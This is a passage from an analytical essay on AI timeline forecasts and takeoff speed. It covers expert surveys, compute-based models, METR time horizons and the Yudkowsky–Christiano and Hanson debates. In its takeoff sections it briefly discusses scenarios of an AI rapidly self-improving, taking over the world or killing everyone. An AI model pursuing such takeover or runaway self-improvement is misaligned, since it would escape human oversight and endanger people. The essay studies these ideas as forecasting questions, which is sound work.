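Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Graphics cards costing one or two thousand dollars reached roughly that speed in the early 2020s, at least for the simple arithmetic that neural networks use. But it was not his first. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could provide enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he had in mind a supercomputer in about 20 years, and by the mid-1980s a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030. Nobody had been willing to pay for the larger machines, and his estimate of the power required had also grown a hundredfold.

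Others reasoned similarly. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) expected many computers to have substantially more raw power than a human brain by around 2020. He thought that by 2031, rather general problem solvers would outdo most people in many commercially important fields. He called this a trivial prediction because so many experts would agree with it. He also admitted that his hope of living to see the result (he was born in 1963) might have influenced the patterns he found in history.

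These forecasts included little explanation of how a fast computer would become an intelligent one. Schmidhuber was simply convinced that software would keep up. Moravec expected researchers to develop the right programs once they had the computers, and he had some evidence for this. When common computers ran at about 10 million instructions per second, programs that read printed text relied on features programmers designed by hand. Above 100 million, programs that learned from examples replaced them. This observation has held up better than his calculations about the brain, because it describes how cheaper computing changes which methods work.

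Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sided with neither the symbolic researchers nor the supporters of neural networks. In a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, and objected to people who still marketed them as revolutionary. He wrote that this failure did not justify any particular conclusion, though he is sometimes quoted as if he had treated it as evidence against the method. He also thought that classical symbolic AI would fail even on a computer the size of the moon. In the comments, he described himself as "no fan of neurons", and he did not foresee how soon neural networks would succeed.

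His low opinion was common at the time. Understanding AI's history of the deep learning boom describes how its writer took a course at Princeton that same autumn and came away thinking neural networks were a backwater.

### Did experts bring their dates forward after 2012?

AlexNet's victory quickly changed minds in computer vision. Fei-Fei Li recalls that most of her colleagues had regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". When Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence, LeCun stood up and called them an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision. But neither was talking about general AI, and it is not obvious how much closer a program that labels photographs brings it.

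Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer of 170 respondents was 2040. The 29 from a list of the most cited AI authors gave a median of 2050.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began its own series of surveys in 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The later dates in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. AI Impacts conducted that survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

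| Survey | Respondents | Year of 50 percent chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts asked about a more demanding level of AI and surveyed different people, so the move from 2040 to 2061 does not mean that researchers became more pessimistic after AlexNet. Nobody put the same question to the same kind of researchers before and after 2012, so forecasts could have shifted modestly at that time.

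The later surveys are easier to compare because almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Between 2016 and 2022, researchers introduced the transformer, built a program that beat the world's best Go players, and trained GPT-3, yet the forecast moved by only two years. It then moved by 12 years between 2022 and October 2023. (Korzekwa and colleagues give 13 years in the published paper, which implies a 2022 date of 2060.) Language models are the most likely cause, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between these two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, which may explain part of the change.

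The wording of the question affects forecasts more than the years between 2016 and 2024 did. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. Answers to the occupations question gave a 50 percent chance by 2116 in the 2023 survey and by 2098 in the 2024 survey. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the two questions produced dates 56 years apart in 2024. The forecast for the tasks question has moved by only 19 years since 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that people who choose to work on AI are unusually optimistic about it.

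The latest sample may have the opposite bias. AI Impacts invited 19,874 published researchers, and about one in ten responded. The leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth in AI than people at those companies. A survey with more company staff might therefore have produced an earlier date.

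### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who never doubted neural networks, came to expect machines smarter than people sooner than he once had. He told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think they were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That same month he wrote on Twitter that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

Hinton attributed his shorter estimate to recent language models, and was struck that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. His more general reason was that many copies of a digital network can learn from different data and share what they learn by exchanging weights, which brains cannot do. He had assumed for decades that backpropagation was inferior to whatever the brain does, but he began to suspect that it might be better. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio also shortened his estimate, to between 5 and 20 years,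 and attributed the change to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Ilya Sutskever became confident much earlier. In a 2014 talk on translation, two years after AlexNet, he said that if you train a very big network on a big enough dataset, "success is guaranteed". He considered the question mostly settled once deep networks could be trained. He has since become less sure that size is enough. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the years of scaling were giving way to a new period of research, and he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

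Yudkowsky also came to take the method seriously. In a 2023 TED talk, he made the "wild guess" that something smarter than humanity would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer.

These people are prominent and chose to speak publicly, so their views are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. But Hinton and Bengio attribute the change in their forecasts to the same causes that the surveys found.

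### The bitter lesson

In 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that throughout the history of AI, general methods that use more computing power have eventually outperformed the alternatives. In his account, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back, and others overtook them with search or learning on faster computers. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

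In *2019 News*, his summary of the year, gwern called Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" the most extensively discussed editorial on deep learning. He went further than Sutton and argued that researchers could reach general AI by training a very large number of simple units for a long time on varied tasks. He wrote that critics had said for years that greater size would stop helping, but it had kept helping. He admitted that self-driving cars remained a "bitter mystery".

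The history of neural networks only partly supports Sutton. His essay explains well why support vector machines, with their fixed kernels, lost to networks that learned their own features. But the networks that won at vision were convolutional, and LeCun had designed them around human knowledge of how images work. Sutton's lesson also applies only to methods that can already use extra computing power, and very deep networks with badly scaled starting weights could not.

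*Understanding AI's history* draws almost the opposite moral from AlexNet. It argues that AlexNet teaches people to distrust conventional wisdom, which now includes the belief in scaling, and warns against letting the lesson "harden into dogma". Sutton's essay gives no dates for general AI. To predict a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing general AI needs and when someone will be able to pay for it.

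### Forecasting from training compute

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt in 2020, in a draft report for Open Philanthropy called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She improved on Moravec by considering the computing needed to train such a system as well as to run it.

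The wiki article *Hans Moravec* compares the two estimates. Moravec's early figure for running a finished program was 10¹³ operations per second and Cotra's was about 10¹⁶, which is fairly close. But she estimated that training the program would take around 10³³ operations in total. Moravec did give training some thought. In 1998 he imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would train programs and copy them into robots. If the robot's computer ran at his later figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second, the factory computer would need about 300 million years to perform 10³³ operations.

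A simplified version of Cotra's model, with round numbers close to hers, works like this:

1. **Estimate the size of the finished system.** It performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly ten times a common estimate for the brain.
2. **Estimate the training compute.** This is the FLOP per second, multiplied by the seconds of experience in each training example and by the number of examples. If an example lasts 10⁴ seconds, or almost three hours, and training takes 10¹³ examples, the total is 10¹⁶ × 10⁴ × 10¹³ = 10³³ FLOP.
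3. **Estimate the cost over time.** One dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Suppose the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every three years.
4. **Estimate the largest budget.** Suppose someone will spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025, and that this sum doubles every two years.
5. **Find the year in which the budget covers the cost.**

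| Year | Cost of the training run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $62 trillion | $6 billion |
| 2035 | $4.9 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | $380 billion | $180 billion |
| 2041 | $230 billion | $260 billion |

Cotra repeated the calculation with a range of training requirements, from the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood to all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution. She weighted the results by how plausible she found each requirement, and allowed for limits on how far prices and algorithms could improve. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative.

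Because the cost of compute falls and the budget rises exponentially, even large errors in the estimated compute requirement change the forecast date only modestly. If training took ten times as much compute, the date in this example would be less than three years later. If the budget stayed at $1 billion forever, the date would be about 11 years later.

Yudkowsky objected to using the brain's computation as a starting point, as both Cotra and Moravec had. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general AI will arrive when a computer can run on 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect an artificial system to need as many operations as a brain, since it may work in a completely different way.

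In the second step, Cotra extrapolated the number of examples from the way data requirements grow with the size of existing networks. She assumed that gradient descent would still find good weights in a far larger network, on examples that last hours instead of fractions of a second. A forecaster in 1990 could have correctly predicted when a 30-layer network would become affordable, but with the starting weights then in use, the network would have learned nothing. The third step doesn't cover this possibility, because it treats new ideas as making something that already works steadily cheaper. Cotra assigned about a 10 percent probability to all her estimates of the requirement being too low, but a blocking problem could stop progress at any budget.

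### METR's time horizons

Since 2025, many forecasters have extrapolated from what AI systems can do instead of from the cost of training them. Their main source is METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon as follows:

1. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task several times.
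3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k). Here t is the time a skilled person needs, k sets how steep the curve is, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

For example, a model with a 60-minute horizon and k = 0.85 completes about 76 percent of 15-minute tasks and 24 percent of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of 12 minutes or less. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can reliably complete one-hour tasks.

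In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released nine months apart. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

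Forecasts of when models will handle month-long tasks depend heavily on the trend used. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Growing from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, requires about 3.4 doublings. That would take about ten months if the time horizon doubles every 89 days, or about 22 months if it doubles every 196 days.

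It is becoming hard to tell which trend is right. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones. The tasks also have clear goals and easily checked results, unlike much of the work people do in a month. Extending the trend has the same weakness as Cotra's second step, because it assumes that developers will keep finding ways to make training work, as they did in the years the trend covers.

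### Where forecasts stand now

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the essayist Scott Alexander gives general AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045, based partly on METR's trend. He defines general AI as a system that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks it could take longer if developers run short of computing power around 2028, or if models can't learn continuously on the job.

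*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, whose median forecast is much more cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the chance by 2050 is only about 40 percent, and the panel's median date without that condition must be later.

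Such questions are easy to misread because the experts are predicting what other panelists will say. In an earlier survey, they estimated what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The institute has also warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

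Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus make predictions about two kinds of general AI. The weaker kind must pass a fixed set of tests, and the stronger kind must also control a robot that can assemble a model car.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
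| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats most top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, given general AI by 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |

Part of this 70-year spread comes from the definitions, since more demanding definitions tend to produce later dates. But forecasters also disagree about whether general AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, in which 22 percent said that it did and another 24 percent expected it within two years. In the same poll, 52 percent said that reaching general AI requires a fundamental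 breakthrough. The sample is small and may not be representative.

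## Does the history point to sudden or to gradual growth?

Deep networks disappointed people for decades, then overtook most rival methods within a few years. Some people infer that one missing technique can hold back a great deal of progress, and that finding the next one will cause a sudden jump. If so, forecasters who extend trend lines could be badly surprised, as could anyone counting on a few years' warning before AI becomes dangerous. This inference depends on earlier breakthroughs having caused such jumps, and AlexNet is the obvious one to check.

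### How many years was AlexNet worth?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in years. It calculates how long the earlier rate of progress would have taken to reach AlexNet's result, then subtracts the time that actually passed. The group was looking for technologies that had jumped more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

The winning programs in the ImageNet competition mislabeled 28.2 percent of the pictures in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points. In 2012, AlexNet mislabeled 16.4 percent, a further improvement of 9.4 points. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken about 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead.

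Raw error is a questionable scale, because going from 50 to 49 percent is much easier than going from 2 to 1 percent. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, on which every halving is equal progress, and got four years of progress. With 1 divided by the error, it got six. AlexNet did not pass the ten-year mark on any of the three scales.

However, the earlier trend is a line through two points, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". Repeating the calculation with a slightly different winner in 2011 shows how much this matters.

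| Winning error in 2011 | Years ahead, raw error | Years ahead, logarithm | Years ahead, 1/error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% (one point better) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8% (one point worse) | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

A one-point difference in one team's score could have changed AI Impacts' estimate of AlexNet's lead to anywhere from 18 months to almost 12 years. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Progress with other methods may therefore have been stalling, which would make AlexNet's lead larger than AI Impacts estimated. The analysis is decent evidence that AlexNet was not decades ahead of its time, but it doesn't show whether the jump was modest or large.

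After AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the winning error rate fell to 11.7 percent in 2013, 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.6 percent in 2015. That is a drop of about 40 percent a year, compared with less than 9 percent between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet raised the rate of progress as well as the level of performance, and over three years the faster rate reduced the error more than the original jump had.

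### Sudden for one network, gradual for the field

Most of the remedies researchers found between 2006 and 2015 improved the best results by small amounts. Layer-wise pre-training and better starting weights each lowered the error on MNIST digits by a fraction of a percentage point, and residual connections lowered a 34-layer network's error on ImageNet by 3.5 points.

The same kind of remedy could, however, determine whether a particular network trained at all, as slightly larger starting weights did for Kaiming He's 30-layer network. The field as a whole saw no such jump because a 22-layer network already worked with the older weights. Researchers who could not train one design used another, so the best available result improved much less than the failing network's did.

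An obstacle can therefore completely block one design and still delay the field only slightly, if a similar design works. In the early 1960s no such alternative existed, because nobody had a dependable way to train any network with hidden layers. But removing that obstacle in 1986 did not cause a sudden jump in progress either. Networks trained with backpropagation first solved toy problems, then read postal codes in 1989 and bank checks in the 1990s, and AlexNet came 26 years after the obstacle was removed.

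### Does a weaker version always come first?

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated at length, in writing, whether powerful AI would arrive in the same piecemeal way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 percent a year, compared with 3 or 4 percent recently, so people would notice. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

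Christiano argues from financial incentives that growth will be gradual. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform it, and the profits would have given them every reason to do so. If the final system can improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have reached the same point first.

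Yudkowsky agreed that forerunners always exist, but he denied that a machine with 95 percent of the technology has anything like 95 percent of the effect. One of his examples was chimpanzees, which have nearly the same brain as humans but have not got even a tenth of the way to the moon. Another was the nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next, so small differences compound as they do in vanishing and exploding gradients. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size over 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold.

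Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every version of a product useful and will find the valuable abilities early. Yudkowsky replied that a small change to the brain still gave humans abilities in many fields at once, which proves that some designs can improve this way, whatever they were optimized for.

Yudkowsky suggested comparing the decisive AI to a system that works only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalization. Christiano thought this would happen "all the time for individual AI projects" but not at the leading edge, where people have already found the easy improvements. The history of 2006 to 2015 supports him, since the remedies made particular networks trainable but improved on the best previous results only modestly.

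Yudkowsky also asked whether adding the transformer to graphs of performance against model size would make them jump. Christiano said not really, though he had only one good graph in mind. Gundlach's later experiments partly support both views. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing, so whether a graph jumps depends on the scale it covers. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, saying that the decisive technology might make little difference on existing tasks and then improve much faster on others.

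Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more over Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016, years before most people expected. Yudkowsky saw this as a break in the trend, while Christiano attributed it to a large laboratory entering a field of lone programmers. A week later, after working through the ratings, Christiano estimated that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of schedule, a larger jump than he had first thought. He still held that such jumps become rare once an industry spends heavily on a technology. AlexNet fits this account too, because three people built it with two graphics cards, and companies now spend far more on training.

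Yudkowsky's best answer was that heavy spending protects against surprises only if the money goes to the right place. The Wright brothers' airplane did not come from the main vehicle industries. In his view, the decisive AI could likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a field that is spending its money on something else. Neural networks spent decades in that position, while funders preferred symbolic AI and researchers preferred support vector machines. Yet working versions were reading checks during those decades. Christiano would expect a weaker version like this to come first, and Yudkowsky would expect most people to miss its importance, as most did.

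Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a bet that could settle the matter. Christiano predicted that AI coding assistants would become steadily more valuable. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead in two. Christiano complained that someone who predicts so little can't later claim that events proved him right. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's view is false.

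### Scoring an earlier debate

Christiano had taken over the gradual side of the argument from the economist Robin Hanson, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating in 2008 on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself from unremarkable to far beyond everyone else within weeks or hours, an event he called "FOOM". Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together.

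*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective essay, scores the predictions that could be checked about 15 years later. Each score depends on whose followers would have been more surprised by events.

- Hanson thought well of Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky called most of it bogus and was right.
- Hanson thought that scans of human brains, running on computers, were slightly more likely to come first than AI written by programmers. Yudkowsky expected AI first, and that looks far more likely now.
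- Yudkowsky thought that different AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned, and that an improvement to one would rarely help another. Hanson expected designs to converge and sharing to become easy. He was right, since most of the field now uses transformers and developers routinely build on one another's networks.
- Yudkowsky thought that algorithms mattered far more than computing power, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Hanson gave much more weight to hardware.

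The essay puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, though its author could understand someone calling it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. The last two points matter most to whether growth will be sudden. If improvements spread easily, no single project is likely to pull far ahead. If progress takes a lot of hardware, it also takes time and money, and outsiders can notice it in advance.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats AlexNet as the main evidence on hardware, because Krizhevsky's team ran mostly old methods on graphics cards. Hanson had written almost the same thing before AlexNet, that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". Readers of the essay objected that researchers in 2008 would still have needed years to invent methods that make use of today's chips, but could have built useful language models on their own hardware if they had been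 given today's papers. The objection has some force, since no amount of computing would have trained He's 30-layer network with the old starting weights. But even the small language models these readers had in mind would have needed a supercomputer in 2008, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's idea that a desktop computer could be enough.

The sharing of discoveries has also become less dependable evidence for Hanson's view. Researchers published ReLUs, batch normalization and residual connections, and everyone could use them within months. The leading companies now publish less, so one of them might keep a comparable discovery to itself for longer.

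### A cheap method that nobody has found yet

Much of Hanson's case would no longer apply if the next advance needed very little computing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects such an advance. He argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at working things out in practically every field. He expects a different, more brain-like method to achieve superintelligence, and to arrive abruptly.

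He reasons as follows:

1. The human cortex appears to be one general learning method, repeated about 100 million times over. The instructions for it fit into a fairly small genome, so it can't be endlessly complicated, and it was enough to invent farming, science and rockets.
2. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.
3. The brain's computations suggest to him that a program using this method could learn to human level on about one gaming graphics card. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers spent on language models in 2022.
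4. Once the method did anything impressive, it would need very little further work to become superintelligent, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years.

The argument for sudden growth depends mostly on the fourth step. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes thinks this also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, like AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a good human player took most of the effort, and going far beyond it took little more. Byrnes therefore expects the new method to look useless until shortly before it overtakes people. He expects at most two years between its first seeming relevant and superintelligence, and thinks both could come in a single training run.

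A natural reply for Christiano is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare but points to Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, which people could have invented much earlier. He could also have cited the starting weights of 2010. He adds that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck took years to clear after the method first worked, and he can't think of one.

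The history of neural networks suggests that failing to think of the next bottleneck is poor evidence that there isn't one. After 1986, people who believed they had the missing training rule ran into fading gradients, overfitting, badly scaled weights and the difficulty of training very deep plain networks, most of which they had not foreseen. Byrnes can reply that much of the delay after 1986 came from slow computers, which today's researchers don't have. That is a good reply if computing power was the main constraint, as gwern argues. In that case, a late discovery would also be more explosive than an early one.

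Byrnes's estimate of the hardware is easier to challenge. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each needs one byte of memory, a copy of the brain would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times as much as the largest gaming cards hold. Byrnes would have to show that a program could do the same job while storing far fewer numbers, which is possible but unproven. Several newer designs for language models have matched the transformer without clearly beating it. This is consistent with Byrnes's belief that current methods share a limit, but it is equally consistent with no vastly better method being within easy reach.

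### One test jumps while the average climbs

Two measurements from 2026 seem to support opposite sides. The first is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the highest-scoring of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent on September 3, using the standard software that allows fair comparison between companies.

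The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024. The index therefore kept to its trend while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than a hundredfold.

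The way Epoch builds the index explains how both can be true. It gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty and a steepness, and chooses these numbers so that the following formula matches the known results as closely as possible:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty))).

The score again follows a sigmoid as ability rises. A model far below a test's difficulty scores almost nothing, and gains in ability barely change its score until it nears that difficulty, when the same gains change it a lot. In the following example, ability rises by 15 points every year, starting 7 points below the difficulty of two imaginary tests.

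| Months | Ability minus difficulty | Score, steepness 0.75 | Score, steepness 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 2 | −4.5 | 3% | 29% |
| 4 | −2 | 18% | 40% |
| 6 | +0.5 | 59% | 52% |

The same models appear to make a breakthrough on a test where scores rise steeply and ordinary progress on one where scores rise gradually. At any time, scores are rising steeply on a few tests and are near 0 or 100 percent on others, so an index that combines many tests rises smoothly.

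However, the steepness of 0.75 was chosen to resemble ARC-AGI-3, so it doesn't explain why a real test would be so steep. A test would be this steep if one wrong guess about a game's rules spoiled everything afterwards. Developers may also have started to work on the skill once the test drew attention to it, which fits Christiano's rule that neglected problems improve fastest. The software around the model matters as well. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Adding this one missing part raised the score by 37 points without any change to the model, much as better starting weights allowed He's network to train.

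These results are some evidence against Byrnes's view, because he thinks current methods are bad at tasks like working out unfamiliar rules. They don't refute it, since his own example was founding a company, which is much harder than a short game.

The index's smooth line up to now can't rule out a future jump. Byrnes expects the decisive method to look irrelevant until shortly before the end, and Yudkowsky expects the largest jump only after some threshold, such as AI that can improve itself. The index is stronger evidence against the idea that sudden jumps are normal in AI, because it has covered several new training methods without showing a jump. Yudkowsky also expected jumps along the way, for example in what coding assistants can do, and on that point ARC-AGI-3 supports him better than the index does.

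Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months after the speedup began, so reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, though spending was also rising quickly. By September 2026 the score had risen about 36 points, compared with 19 at the old rate. The extra gain equals about two years of progress at the old rate, which is less than AI Impacts' lowest estimate for AlexNet, and it built up over 29 months instead of arriving all at once. Someone who extended the old trend in early 2024 would now be two years behind, even without having missed any single breakthrough.

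## Is another obstacle of this kind still ahead?

Steady progress on tests can hide an obstacle if no test measures the missing ability. Several prominent researchers believe this is happening now. The abilities they mention most are learning from few examples, acting reliably over long periods, and continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release without losing what it knows.

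### Who expects a missing piece

Yann LeCun takes the firmest position. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He works instead on systems that learn from video how the physical world behaves.

Ilya Sutskever thinks existing methods will keep improving but fall short. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". For example, a model told about a bug in its code may introduce a second bug while fixing it, then bring back the first while fixing the second. Sutskever says he has opinions about what principle is missing but can't discuss them freely, so nobody else can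 check them.

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy estimated that it will take a decade before an AI agent can do the work of an employee or intern. Fortune (2025) reported this more broadly, as a forecast that general AI is at least ten years away. Karpathy listed several things that agents lack, including continual learning, and called the problems tractable but difficult. He based the estimate on intuition after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

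Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted both interviews, has argued for the importance of continual learning more than most, but he told Karpathy that he had "no prior" about whether it would take 5, 10 or 50 years. The history supports his caution, because the time between identifying what is missing and finding it has varied widely. Hawkins described the missing training rule in 1961, 25 years before most researchers had one, whereas Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published LSTM only six years after Hochreiter's diagnosis.

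The leading laboratories are more confident. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that if the trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Inventions sustained that trend in the past, so continuing it may require new ones. Researchers outside the laboratories tend to be more doubtful. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large majority of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI.

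### Why new learning overwrites old

A language model's weights normally stop changing when its developer finishes training. The model can still use its context, the text it is currently working with, but loses that text when the conversation ends unless another program saves it. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

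The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on whatever it encounters, but each weight contributes to many answers, so a change that improves one can spoil another. For example, a linear unit with two weights, both 0.5, has learned to answer 1 when both inputs are 1. It is then trained to answer 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, a case in which it currently answers 0.5. Because the second input is 0, gradient descent changes only the first weight, lowering it to 0. The unit now gets the new case right, but it answers 0.5 instead of 1 in the old one.

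Weights of 0 and 1 would have handled both cases, and gradient descent finds them if it trains on both together. The unit loses the old answer only because the new training leaves out the old example. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a network that had learned to add one to a number lost the skill while learning to add two.

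Developers can avoid it by mixing old examples with the new ones. This works for an occasional update, but it would be expensive to do every night for millions of users. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind proposed a cheaper method, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

total error = error on the new task + ½λ × sum of (importance × change²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, both weights are equally important to the old answer. With λ and both importances equal to 1, the first weight stops at 0.25. The unit then answers 0.25 instead of 0 in the new case and 0.75 instead of 1 in the old one. The penalty has produced a compromise between the two cases, although a perfect solution exists.

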